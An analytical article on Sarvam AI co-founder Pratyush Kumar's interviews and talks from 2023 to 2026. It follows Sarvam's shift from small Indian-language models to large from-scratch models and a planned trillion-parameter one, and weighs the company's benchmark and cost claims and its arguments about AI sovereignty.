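# Pratyush Kumar's interviews, podcasts and conference talks on Indian AI

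## Who Pratyush Kumar is, and what he argued from 2023 to May 2025

Pratyush Kumar is an Indian computer scientist and a co-founder of Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) for Indian languages. NDTV's *Meet Pratyush Kumar, Co-Brain Of Sarvam AI* traces his career: an electrical engineering degree from IIT Bombay in 2009, a doctorate in computer engineering from ETH Zurich in 2014, IBM Research from 2015, two years at Microsoft Research, and a faculty post at IIT Madras from 2018 to 2021. He is still adjunct faculty there. He also led AI4Bharat, a lab at IIT Madras that publishes open-source translation and speech tools for Indian languages. AI4Bharat says its work is used in translation for the Supreme Court and in voice payments.

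In August 2023 Kumar founded Sarvam with Vivek Raghavan, an engineer who had spent about fifteen years on India's public digital systems, chiefly Aadhaar, the national biometric identity register. The two have given interviews together, and some quotes attributed to Sarvam are Raghavan's. An undated Sarvam AI company page lists Raghavan as chief executive and Kumar as chief technology officer, while press reports from 2026 call Kumar the chief executive.

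Sarvam's main products are built on large language models (LLMs), systems that learn to produce and process language from very large amounts of text. Developers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small language model has up to several billion parameters and runs on modest hardware. A developer can train a model from scratch, starting from random parameter values. It is cheaper to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means taking a model whose parameters anyone may download and training it further, for example to improve its Hindi. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and its cost rises with the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes.

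Until the spring of 2025, Kumar and his company, Sarvam, argued mostly for small, cheap models that handle Indian languages well. Then the Indian government chose Sarvam to build a much larger model, and critics began to judge the company by a different standard.

### The record of his appearances

Much of what Kumar has said in public is available only in part. Analytics India Magazine quoted both founders at some length in December 2023. Business Today's *There's no reason we can't do these things in India* (2026) contains edited excerpts that identify which founder is speaking. Zarabi (2026), in *Dr Pratyush Kumar, CEO, Sarvam AI*, and Business Today's *India's Sovereign AI Breakthrough* (2026) provide video with a short summary. Business Today (2026) and NDTV reported on his talks at the February 2026 summits. New India Abroad announced a talk at Stanford beforehand, and AskFuzz, a news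 aggregator, condensed a Times of India report on a session at the summit of CII, an Indian industry association.

| Date | Venue | Interviewer | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Interview with both founders | Not named | Article with quotations in Analytics India Magazine |
| Undated | Accel AI Summit, "Building LLMs for Bharat" | None (talk) | Abstract, slides, and a video behind a sign-up form |
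| 31 May 2025 | SparX podcast | Mukesh Bansal | Recording |
| 16 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | None (talk) | News report in Business Today |
| 18 February 2026 | NDTV Ind.AI Summit, New Delhi | Not named | News report and short video from NDTV |
| 19 February 2026 | Business Today, at the India AI Impact Summit | Siddharth Zarabi | Video and news reports |
| 23 February 2026 | Business Today | Siddharth Zarabi | Video from Business Today |
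| 17 March 2026 | Business Today, with Raghavan | Siddharth Zarabi | Edited excerpts in Business Today |
| 20 May 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | None (talk) | Advance notice in New India Abroad |
| Date not reported | CII Business Summit | Not named | Summary of a news report in AskFuzz |

Kumar is not on the agendas of Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit* (2023) or *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025). No talk by him has turned up at events run by Nasscom, the Indian software industry association.

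### The early case for small models

Sarvam became widely known in December 2023, when it announced $41 million of investment and, days later, its first model, OpenHathi. The model was a version of Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters, to which Sarvam had added Hindi. Kumar told Analytics India Magazine that the team had deliberately picked the best-known open model, to "show that it is possible to add Indian language to it". More of his quoted remarks were about what should come after the model. Sarvam was preparing a low-cost platform for building, testing and running applications. He cared most about "placing these models in the hands of application developers", because people's use of the applications would yield data to improve the models. Raghavan answered the questions about revenue, mentioning subscriptions and custom models but adding that nothing was concrete yet.

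In *Sarvam's Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023), the venture capital firm Peak XV says the founders liked to ask how to deliver $10 worth of AI value to 500 million Indians by 2030. (UPI is India's instant payment system.) Peak XV had invested in the company and was promoting it, and it attributes the question to both men. Still, the target explains much of what followed. Ten dollars per person leaves very little to spend on each answer, so a model that costs too much to run would miss the target, however capable it is.

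The cost problem was worse in Hindi. A model's tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, learns its vocabulary mainly from English, so it breaks Hindi words into many fragments. Sarvam AI wrote in its technical report *OpenHathi Series* (2023) that the same content took three to four times as many tokens in Hindi as in English with the GPT and Llama tokenisers. Hindi users therefore paid several times as much for the same answer and waited longer for it.

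Sarvam began by training a new tokeniser on 100,000 Hindi documents and merging its 16,000 entries with Llama's 32,000. The merged tokeniser kept about 70% of Hindi words whole. Sarvam next taught the model to translate between Hindi and English, using 1.25 billion tokens of source text in each language. It then trained the model on passages whose sentences alternated between Hindi and English, so the model had to use the preceding Hindi sentence to predict an English word. Throughout, Sarvam trained a small set of added parameters (a low-rank adapter) and left most of the original model unchanged to preserve its English.

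The alternating passages came largely from machine-translated Wikipedia articles because Hindi text was scarce. Hindi Wikipedia then had about 150,000 articles, some 2% of the English number. Everyone in this debate agrees that Indian-language text is scarce in the data behind the leading models, but their estimates vary widely. Peak XV wrote of less than 1%, and others have put it anywhere from under 0.01% to 3%, depending on which data they had in mind. This scarcity favours adapting an existing model, because a developer who starts from Llama keeps what it learned from English and needs only enough Hindi text to make that knowledge usable in Hindi. Sarvam AI gave a second reason, which was that better open models were appearing quickly and a cheap, general recipe could be applied again to the next one. Other groups had reached the same view, and AI4Bharat lists Kannada, Tamil and Odia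 versions of Llama from this period.

In Sarvam's own tests, a fine-tuned OpenHathi beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at translating English into Hindi and lost only a little of Llama's ability in English. It did much worse on open-ended questions. When it answered directly in Hindi, its reply was better than GPT-3.5's only 12% of the time. That rose to 40% when it first wrote its answer in English and then rewrote it in Hindi, which suggests that its knowledge was still tied to English. The press claim that OpenHathi matched GPT-3.5 in Indian languages is true for particular tasks after fine-tuning, but not for general conversation.

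Speech became a main theme in August 2024, when Sarvam launched its platform. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024) set out four ideas for AI in India: voice in many languages, small and efficient models, agents that carry out tasks, and respect for sovereignty, which then meant keeping data in the country and following Indian law. The voice agents worked in ten languages, by telephone, on WhatsApp or inside an app, at prices from one rupee a minute, little more than one US cent. The announcement quotes Kumar only once, speaking generally about making AI accessible to every Indian. He made the argument for speech himself in a later interview that Business Today (2026) reported, calling India "a voice-first nation" where typing is hard in many languages and people went straight to mobile phones and speech. Small models suit voice agents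 because callers will not wait long for a reply, and a price as low as one rupee a minute has to cover speech recognition, the answer and the synthetic voice.

By then Sarvam had stopped relying on adaptation alone. In 2024 it released two 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, Sarvam 2B in August and Sarvam-1 in October. According to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1*, this had become possible because the company had generated much of the missing text with synthetic-data techniques and built a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens in ten Indian languages. It also had a new tokeniser that needed 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word, where existing multilingual models often needed four to eight. Training took five days on 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs).

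On a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Sarvam-1 averaged 44% in the Indian languages, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model four times its size, averaged 38%. In English, Llama scored 61% and Sarvam-1 scored 48%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so neither model did very well in the Indian languages. Sarvam also reported that its model ran inference four to six times faster than the larger models. It did not publish a cost per request, so it is unclear whether a small Llama model, fine-tuned by a company with more customers to spread the expense over, would have been cheaper still.

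Outlook Business' *Changemakers 2024* has the plainest version of the argument against "bigger is better". More training data means higher costs, which the developer must recover through prices that Indian users cannot pay. Most of the data is in English anyway, so the extra spending does little to make answers in Marathi more accurate. A smaller body of text, chosen for Indian languages, could be both cheaper and better. The profile doesn't quote Kumar directly, so this is the magazine's summary of the company's reasoning, and it is inaccurate in places (it credits Google's Gemma models to Hugging Face, a site that hosts them). His talk for the venture capital firm Accel would be a better source, but its public abstract describes it only as a broader and more local look at what generative AI can do for "Bharat", the Hindi name for India. SeedToScale's *Building LLMs for Bharat with AI4Bharat's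 Pratyush Kumar* has the same text alongside a set of slides.

Early on, Kumar argued for small models more consistently than for any one way of building them. Sarvam adapted a foreign model when Hindi text was scarce and trained its own once it could generate the text, but it aimed for a low price per answer in both phases.

### The government's choice of Sarvam

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme to fund computing power and domestic AI models, with a budget of about Rs 10,370 crore ($1.2 billion). In January 2025, ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the IT ministry called for proposals to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build applications on. It received 67 proposals, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, and in April it chose Sarvam to build a multilingual model of 70 billion parameters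 that could reason and handle speech. The award included six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Wadhwani Foundation's *India’s pragmatic path to large language models (LLMs)*.

In Sarvam AI's announcement, Kumar's co-founder Raghavan promised models "from scratch" and spoke of critical national infrastructure. Kumar described the plan in engineering terms: Sarvam-Large for advanced reasoning, Sarvam-Small for real-time applications, and Sarvam-Edge for compact tasks on a device, all in collaboration with AI4Bharat. Sarvam-Small and Sarvam-Edge continued the earlier line, while Sarvam-Large was new. The company also now used "sovereignty" to mean that India should build the model itself from the ground up, whereas in August 2024 it had used the word for where data is stored and whose law governs it.

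The Wadhwani Foundation doubted that this was wise. It recommended that India take open models such as Llama, France's Mistral and the Emirati model Falcon, customise them with Indian data, and fine-tune them for government, farming and education, at a fraction of the cost. Sarvam had made nearly the same case with OpenHathi sixteen months earlier.

### Sarvam-M and its critics

Sarvam's next release did follow that advice, and it was met with scorn. Sarvam-M, published on 23 May 2025, has 24 billion parameters and supports ten Indian languages. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes it as an exploration of post-training, the training that follows learning from raw text. The team gathered 11.5 million prompts, cut them to 3.7 million varied and difficult ones, and translated about a third into Indian languages, using native script, Roman letters and the everyday mix with English. After fine-tuning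 the model on these, the team trained it further by rewarding answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics, coding and instruction following.

The first complaint was that the model was foreign. In *Can Sarvam justify its $53 mn backing and govt mandate*, Agarwal (2025) quoted Puneet Pandey, whose company runs the astrology service AstroSage AI. Pandey said Sarvam had money, government connections and GPUs, but had "simply fine-tuned" an existing model. He argued that hundreds of Indian firms, including his own, had done the same.

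Pandey was right on the facts, and Sarvam had hidden nothing. Sarvam explained in its own report that the M stands for Mistral, and the base is the French firm's Mistral Small. NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025) gives the exact version, and AIKosh's *sarvamM* (2025), in the Indian government's model repository, lists the same base. Sarvam also used other foreign models. It used Llama models to sort and translate its prompts and Google's Gemini to help judge answers, and it found that DeepSeek R1 wrote the best answers in formal Indian languages. About 0.5% of the generated material had a political slant that the team had to remove. In one case, the answer to a question about American redistricting stated Beijing's policy of non-interference. None of this would have mattered much in 2023, but it gave critics an easy target a month after the government had picked Sarvam to build a sovereign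 model, even though Sarvam-M was not the model the government had commissioned.

Deedy Das, an investor at the American venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, criticized Sarvam-M for a lack of demand. He posted that it had drawn 23 downloads in its first two days, and called this embarrassing compared with Dia, a speech model by two Korean students that had about 200,000 downloads in a month. Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model* quotes his conclusion that nobody was asking for "a marginally improved 24B Indic language model".

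"Marginally" is only partly true. Sarvam-M improved greatly on Mistral Small, scoring 79% instead of 64% on an Indian-language version of MMLU, though it lost one point in English. Its lead over the best rivals depended on the test. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 77% on the same Indian-language questions, but on school mathematics in romanised Indian languages, Sarvam-M scored 82% and the next best model in Sarvam's comparison scored 63%. All these figures come from Sarvam.

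The download count is harder to establish. StartupTalky reported 334 downloads after two days, while Das reported 23. The blog post *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* said the Hugging Face counter had reached 269,186 by 4 June. Its author liked the model but saw so little discussion of it that he could not tell whether the number was genuine. The government repository shows 76 downloads. The early figures were certainly low, but the June figure is weak evidence of how much people used the model.

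Several people defended Sarvam. Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M* reports that Vembu, of the software company Zoho, wrote that none of his own products had been an instant hit, and that instant success is "neither necessary nor sufficient to succeed long term". The investor Pratyush Chaudhury pointed to the shortage of GPUs and of Indian-language data. Others noted that ordinary users never visit Hugging Face. But developers do, and in 2023 Kumar had called getting models into their hands the crucial thing, the start of the cycle that would improve everything else. By his own theory, a slow start among developers was a real problem, if perhaps a temporary one.

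Raghavan and Aashay Sachdeva replied for the company. Raghavan called Sarvam-M an "important stepping stone" toward sovereign AI, according to StartupTalky, and Sachdeva defended its performance with examples of the model answering questions in Hindi from that year's JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for the IITs. The accounts in Outlook Business and by Agarwal do not quote a reply from Kumar.

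On 31 May 2025, eight days after the release, the SparX podcast published a 76-minute interview of Kumar by the entrepreneur Mukesh Bansal. No transcript or detailed press report of the episode has surfaced, so his remarks cannot be compared with the critics' points one by one. His own answer to the critics appeared in print in interviews from February and March 2026, when he could cite Sarvam's models of 30 and 105 billion parameters.

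## The 2026 summit interviews: large models built from scratch at low cost

By February 2026, Kumar could answer the critics of Sarvam-M with two models that Sarvam had trained from scratch. Sarvam launched the models, which have 30 and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In talks and interviews that February and March, Kumar argued that models built in India would serve Indians better than foreign ones, and that Sarvam's had cost far less to build than most people thought possible.

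### The talks and the launch

Two days before the launch, Kumar spoke at the summit about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He said they overlook India's rural population and its range of languages and cultures. According to Business Today, he gave the example that somebody in a village in Maharashtra may feel very differently from somebody in Western Europe. He wanted benchmarks that capture "the subjective experience of people using these things", including their voice, vocabulary and context.

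At the launch on 18 February, Kumar said, "Today we show we can bring our own AI to a billion Indians," according to ThePrint. Both models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 128 small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The computer has to hold the whole model in memory but does arithmetic with only a small part of it, which lowers the cost of each answer. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the smaller model uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) puts the figure for the larger one at about 10 billion. Sarvam trained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens and the larger on 12 trillion, all in India, on GPUs obtained through the IndiaAI Mission.

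Sarvam trained the models' parameters from scratch, but some of its methods came from elsewhere, as they do at most labs. In its account, Sarvam mentions a memory-saving form of attention and a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek had developed and published.

Later on launch day, at the NDTV Ind.AI Summit, Kumar called India "a tremendously hard benchmark for what AI needs to get right". As NDTV's *India A Hard Benchmark For What AI Needs To Get Right* reports, he said that user feedback now improves models within months instead of years, so a developer has to release its technology early. He had said much the same about application developers in 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic can also learn from Indian users. India accounts for a significant share of the worldwide use of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter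 Model*. Raghavan was more worried about this than Kumar. Business Today (2026) quotes him warning that Indian models would not improve fast enough without large-scale use, and asking the government to be "a buyer of first resort".

Siddharth Zarabi of Business Today interviewed Kumar at the summit the next day. Kumar spoke mostly about access. He promised a chat app within days that would take questions by voice or text, in English or Indian languages. Business Today quotes his examples of a student asking about a school topic and a farmer asking about government schemes. Sarvam had also shown its speech tools working over a feature phone at NDTV's event. The two new language models handle only text, so a voice product needs separate Sarvam models to convert the caller's speech to text and the answer back to speech.

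He also told Zarabi that one reason to control the training data is that a model's knowledge, inclinations and biases all depend on it. After a developer has shown the model the world's knowledge, he said, there is a phase "where you align the model to the values you consider important" (quoted in Padmanabhan, 2026, *Sarvam AI can train competitive models*). In 2025, Sarvam had to remove politically slanted answers from the training material for Sarvam-M.

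### What the scores measured

Kumar's best-known figure from the summit is the 84.3% that Sarvam Vision, Sarvam's document-reading model, scored on olmOCR-Bench, ahead of about 80.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. At NDTV's event, he cited internal benchmarks and said Sarvam was "world class" in its work on Indian languages. But his own statement, as quoted in South First's *Sarvam AI unveils LLMs trained for Indian languages* (2026), says the olmOCR-Bench score is for the "English only subset". The result is good, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads Tamil or Odia documents. Sarvam Vision also scored 93.28% on OmniDocBench, whose pages are mainly in English and Chinese. It led Gemini 3 Pro by 87.36% to 82.51% in a third comparison, of word accuracy, which may well involve Indian scripts, but NDTV names neither the test nor the languages.

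Kumar's claims about speech are harder to check. He said that participants in an expert study preferred Sarvam's dubbing tool for overall quality, but South First reports no numbers from the study.

Sarvam built a new test of Indian-language answers for the 30B and 105B models. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and wrote each in both native and Roman script. Including Roman script was sensible, since many Indians type that way. Gemini 3 compared answers in pairs for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length, and the 105B model won 90% of its comparisons on average. On 16 February, Kumar had asked for a measure of how Indian users themselves experience the answers. The test falls well short of that, because the prompts were translated from English and a Google model judged the answers.

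The launch claims about general ability were bolder. Kumar said the 105B model beat DeepSeek's R1, a model about six times its size, on several benchmarks. Sarvam's published table supports this claim. Its model leads a later version of R1 on five of nine tests, mostly in mathematics and tool use, and trails on the other four, including coding. Sarvam also reports that the 105B model beat GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of almost equal size, on 13 of 14 tests.

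Artificial Analysis ran its own tests in April and ranked the models differently. On its Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations, Sarvam 105B scored 18, GLM-4.5-Air scored 23 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Sarvam 30B scored 12, while other models of about 30 billion parameters scored between 17 and 30. The two Sarvam models scored well above Sarvam-M, which had scored 8, and they use fewer parameters per token than the models that beat them. Sarvam 105B also did better than GLM-4.5-Air on multi-step tasks that use tools, but it scored 1.5% on a hard test of work in a computer terminal, where GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5%.

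The most worrying result was on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis's test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and lets a model decline to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72, because both tended to give wrong answers instead of declining. The student and the farmer in Kumar's examples both want facts, and someone listening to a spoken answer has little chance to check it.

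On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released an improved version of its 105B model, Sarvam-105B-1711, which the company itself placed in the "Flash-Lite" class of cheap, lightweight models, named after Google's budget model. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, cites a user's post on X that gives it an average of 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. According to the model card, the results come from internal testing. If they hold up, Sarvam is level with Google's cheapest current model at a much lower price, Rs 25 (under 30 US cents) per million output tokens. That would be real progress since April, but Sarvam is still far behind the leading companies' best models.

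### Altman, jugaad and the third pillar

Zarabi asked harder questions in the interview with both founders that Business Today published on 17 March. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested India perhaps shouldn't even try to build such models, and he brought up the stereotype that Indians are better at jugaad, or improvised fixes, than at foundational technology.

Altman made the remark in Delhi in June 2023, in answer to a narrower question. Rajan Anandan, an investor at Peak XV, which later backed Sarvam, had asked whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman said it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and then that it was their job to try anyway. Back in Delhi in February 2025, he said people had taken the remark out of context. He now thought that training was doable, though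 still expensive, and that India should be among the leaders in AI.

Kumar did not mention Altman in the edited excerpts of his reply. He said frugality could mean jugaad, a workaround that amounts to "not doing the right thing", but that Sarvam had done the hard work with fewer resources. He added that the technology had improved so much in two years that we now live in "a deflationary world of AI", and that the idea that only a couple of companies would build LLMs for the whole world no longer held.

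This answers the stereotype well, but it is a weaker answer to Altman. Sarvam spent two to three times the $10 million in Anandan's question, with government help, and its models do not compete with OpenAI's best. In its own account, Sarvam acknowledges that the newest models from other labs come from much larger clusters and budgets, and it compares its 105B model with "previous-generation" ones. Sarvam's experience shows that a small team can now build roughly what the leaders had a year earlier, a big change from 2023, but not that the leaders have lost their advantage at the frontier. Kumar conceded at NDTV's event that the work is capital intensive and that "we need to burn a lot of their chips", meaning Nvidia's (NDTV, *You Need To Have Ability To Suffer*).

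Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the firm AI & Beyond, objected to the praise for thrift in Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment*: "Sometimes we take too much pride in frugality." He commended Sarvam's small team, whose core LLM group Kumar put at about 15 people, but noted that some 4,000 GPUs is a modest cluster by world standards. He thought such teams would matter far more to Indian businesses if they had more money and computing power. Raghavan similarly said in the March interview that Sarvam had been efficient and could achieve much more with greater resources.

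Asked how far India was from becoming a third pillar of world AI beside the United States and China, Kumar said there was "a long way to go". He argued that India had succeeded with Aadhaar and UPI by reaching everyone, and that AI should follow that template. The national goal, in his view, should be to get the technology to as many people as possible while companies like his kept competing globally. Judged by reach, India could do well with models that are cheap and good enough, though he didn't say how good they would have to be.

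Raghavan answered the question about the gap to OpenAI's GPT-5 and did not dispute that it existed. He said that comparing today's models was short-term thinking, and recalled that foreign companies had owned the standards for digital identity before India built Aadhaar on open ones. Without a similar effort in AI, he warned, India risked becoming "a digital colony". Raghavan's remark is sometimes presented as Sarvam's position.

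### What the models cost

The founders have given several cost figures, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Figure | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $25–30 million | Raghavan, February 2026 | Money spent on building the models |
| $25–30 million | Raghavan, March 2026 | "Funding", with computing power at concessional rates |
| About $20 million or slightly less | Kumar, July 2026 | Computing for three models |
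| $5.576 million | DeepSeek, December 2024 | Computing for the final training of one model, DeepSeek-V3 |

At Epoch, Sarvam's first developer conference, Kumar described the result as a "single-digit million dollar model", while acknowledging that a model's cost includes exploratory work and data creation as well as the training run. Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam Unveils New AI Models, Hires Former xAI Researcher Devendra Chaplot* (2026) quotes him as saying that the computing cost less than DeepSeek's "by a significant margin".

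He is wrong on the published totals, since $20 million is more than three times DeepSeek's $5.6 million, and even a third of it, about $6.7 million per model, is higher. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out most of what Kumar counted. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on designs and data. The figure also excludes the cost of the further training DeepSeek did to make R1 from V3.

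The omitted work can be substantial. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open American model, gives no single dollar figure for this reason. To choose one setting for one stage of fine-tuning, its developers tested four values, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. These tests took about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at DeepSeek's rate.

If the comparison covers only the final runs, Kumar is probably right. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. Sarvam 105B used about 10 billion parameters per token on 12 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion on 14.8 trillion, which required more than four times as much computation. If Sarvam's training was as efficient as DeepSeek's, its final run would have cost between $1 million and $2 million. The saving would then come from training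 a smaller model, and most of the $20 million would have gone on the other models, experiments and data. Nobody outside DeepSeek can compare the two companies' full development costs, because DeepSeek has not published its own.

The government discount also complicates the cost figures. The news agency IANS reported in *Sarvam AI Launches 30B & 105B Models* (2026) that Sarvam had received nearly Rs 99 crore, about $11 million, in GPU subsidies. In November Kumar said the IndiaAI Mission gave startups a 40% discount, with the subsidy going to the cloud providers. If Rs 99 crore was 40% of the bill, the full price was about $28 million and Sarvam's share about $17 million. Raghavan's range fits the full price, and Kumar's "about $20 million, or a little bit less" roughly fits Sarvam's share. This may be a coincidence, since neither founder explained his figure that way, and Raghavan also said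 Sarvam gave equity instead of paying the whole amount in cash. A company without such support would have needed more money to do the same work.

### From small models to a trillion parameters

On 20 February, two days after the launch, Kumar warned against treating India as a "small language model country". He said the industry had spent years asking whether India could build foundational systems, and that Sarvam had now settled the question. This account of his remarks relies only on a brief summary in *Don't slot India as Small Language Model nation* (Mishra, 2026). The view he criticized was common. For example, *SLMs for the world*, published by the consultancy EY, presents small language models as India's way to lead the next wave of AI. Sarvam had helped make that view respectable with its 2-billion-parameter models of 2024 and its case for low prices.

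In May, Kumar told an industry summit that Sarvam was preparing to train a larger model, with a trillion parameters, within nine months. He formally announced it at Epoch on 30 July. According to AskFuzz, he said that Sarvam would train the model from scratch and wanted it to be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific work. He expected it within six months, by the end of January 2027. Sarvam also named Devendra Chaplot, a researcher who had worked at Mistral and xAI, to help with the effort. The company had raised $234 million weeks before the announcement.

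Kumar's reasons for building large models are that they can do harder work and have become cheaper to build. In his quoted remarks, he never says that he once favoured small models and changed his mind. He came closest to describing the move from small models to large ones in *The Sarvam Moment*, where he said that Sarvam mainly measured its progress by the share of the knowledge needed for a competitive LLM that it could develop in-house. "Throughout our journey, the goal has been to maximise that fraction," he said. On this account, the small models were steps in learning how to build bigger ones.

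This claim has some merit. In April 2025 Kumar had already described a family of large, small and on-device models, and Sarvam has kept making all three kinds. The mixture-of-experts design also kept much of the low running cost of small models, since Sarvam 30B uses about as many parameters per token as the whole of Sarvam-1 had in 2024. But in 2023 and 2024 the company presented small models as the right choice for India, arguing that Indian users could not pay for anything bigger. It hardly presented them as a step towards a trillion parameters. Falling costs may well have made that argument out of date, and saying so plainly would have been a better defence for Kumar than claiming continuity.

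At Epoch, Sarvam advertised a price of $0.80 per million tokens for its 105B model, against $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Some headlines applied the resulting "five times cheaper" claim to the new trillion-parameter model, but the report gave no price for that model. Kumar also did not say how many of its parameters it would use for each token, which will largely determine the cost of an answer.

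According to an AI-generated item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), Sarvam also argued that India should produce the tokens it consumes so that it does not give foreign AI companies both money and data. The item does not name the speaker. This is a reason to run models in India, which could also be done with the 105B model or a downloaded foreign one. It supports building an Indian trillion-parameter model only if Indian customers would otherwise go abroad for better answers and if renting or borrowing someone else's model is too risky.

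## Owning AI or renting it: from the CII summit to the dispute over Chinese models

In May 2026, Kumar argued that India should build its own AI models rather than keep debating whether to. He was speaking at the Business Summit of CII, the Indian industry association, in a session called "AI & India's Future: Rule Maker or Rule Taker". AskFuzz quotes him as accepting foreign models for the time being ("We can rent it for now") but adding, "you have to build it. You have to own the destiny around that."

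Together with a remark he made in June, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Industry, government, science and manufacturing will all come to depend on foundation models.
2. Much of the economic value will go to whoever owns those models.
3. A customer who merely has access to a model can lose it through somebody else's decision.
4. India is able to train such models itself.

Therefore India may rent models while it has none of its own, but it has to build and own them.

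Kumar presented Sarvam's existing models as a proof of concept that India can train a model "end to end". They are good evidence that an Indian team can handle the data, algorithms and infrastructure, but weaker evidence that its models can replace the ones India rents, since Sarvam 105B scored well below open-weight rivals of similar size in April. The claim about economic value is more doubtful, because India's software services industry grew rich using operating systems and databases that American companies owned.

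Vishal Sirohi, chief executive of Island Computing, gave a better reason for building when he said India has too few engineers who have run AI systems at very large scale. He said the country can buy or finance GPUs and data centres, but "operational depth has to be built at home", according to AskFuzz.

Speakers at the summit also disagreed about what India needs to own. Gautam Adani, whose group is putting a further $100 billion into data centres, divided AI into power, computing and applications. He wanted sovereign ownership of data and computing. Kumar, whose company builds AI models, wanted India to own the models.

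It is also unclear who the owner would be. Sarvam is a private company whose backers include American venture capital firms. According to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, the government was set to receive 1–2% of the company through convertible instruments linked to the computing subsidy. That stake would be worth $15–30 million at Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation. India has more control over the 105B model than over the company because Sarvam published the model's parameters, which lets any Indian organisation run it even if the company fails or changes hands.

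### The Fable restriction

Within weeks, Kumar had an example of the risk. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in American use of export controls. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad and took effect at once. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to block only foreign nationals.

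Kumar responded two days later in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). He called the ban "a good instigation" for more people to recognise the need for sovereignty.

The Commerce Department lifted the short-lived restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

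Kumar's warning holds up despite the quick reversal, because India had no say in either decision. But the episode supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew, which is that customers need a model nobody can switch off. A country can meet that need without building its own model, by downloading an open-weight one. Whoever trained it cannot take the copy back. And an Indian company that had chosen Fable 5 for its ability would not have found Sarvam 105B as capable.

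The Indian government tried to make renting safer. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, raised the matter in Washington, saying that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in technology that India builds into public services. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that American officials told him access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". The assurance came from the government that had just imposed a cutoff, and ANI mentions no binding agreement. By November the ministry was also considering a partial move towards Kumar's position. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that it might ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to give Indian models priority and avoid foreign frontier systems.

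### Indian data centres and Sarvam's usage figures

On 9 September, at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, Kumar extended the argument from models to infrastructure. He said India needs data centres and "token factories" (computing sites that run models for customers) that are not subject to the US Patriot Act. According to Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026), he said this would give companies better control over their data and AI systems.

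The Patriot Act of 2001 widened the US government's powers to obtain business records. The CLOUD Act of 2018 is more relevant to Kumar's point, because it requires American providers to hand over data they control even when they store it abroad. A data centre in Mumbai owned by an American cloud company would therefore not satisfy him. One with an Indian owner probably would, unless the owner did enough business in the United States to fall under American courts' jurisdiction.

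He called 2026 "year one of India building its own AI", although Sarvam had already trained two small models from scratch in 2024. He also said that Sarvam was handling 400 million API calls a day and had handled 350 million minutes of voice AI over the previous twelve months. An API call is a request from one program to another, and one telephone conversation with a voice agent can produce dozens of them as the system transcribes each remark, composes a reply and turns it into speech. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to how many people use Sarvam.

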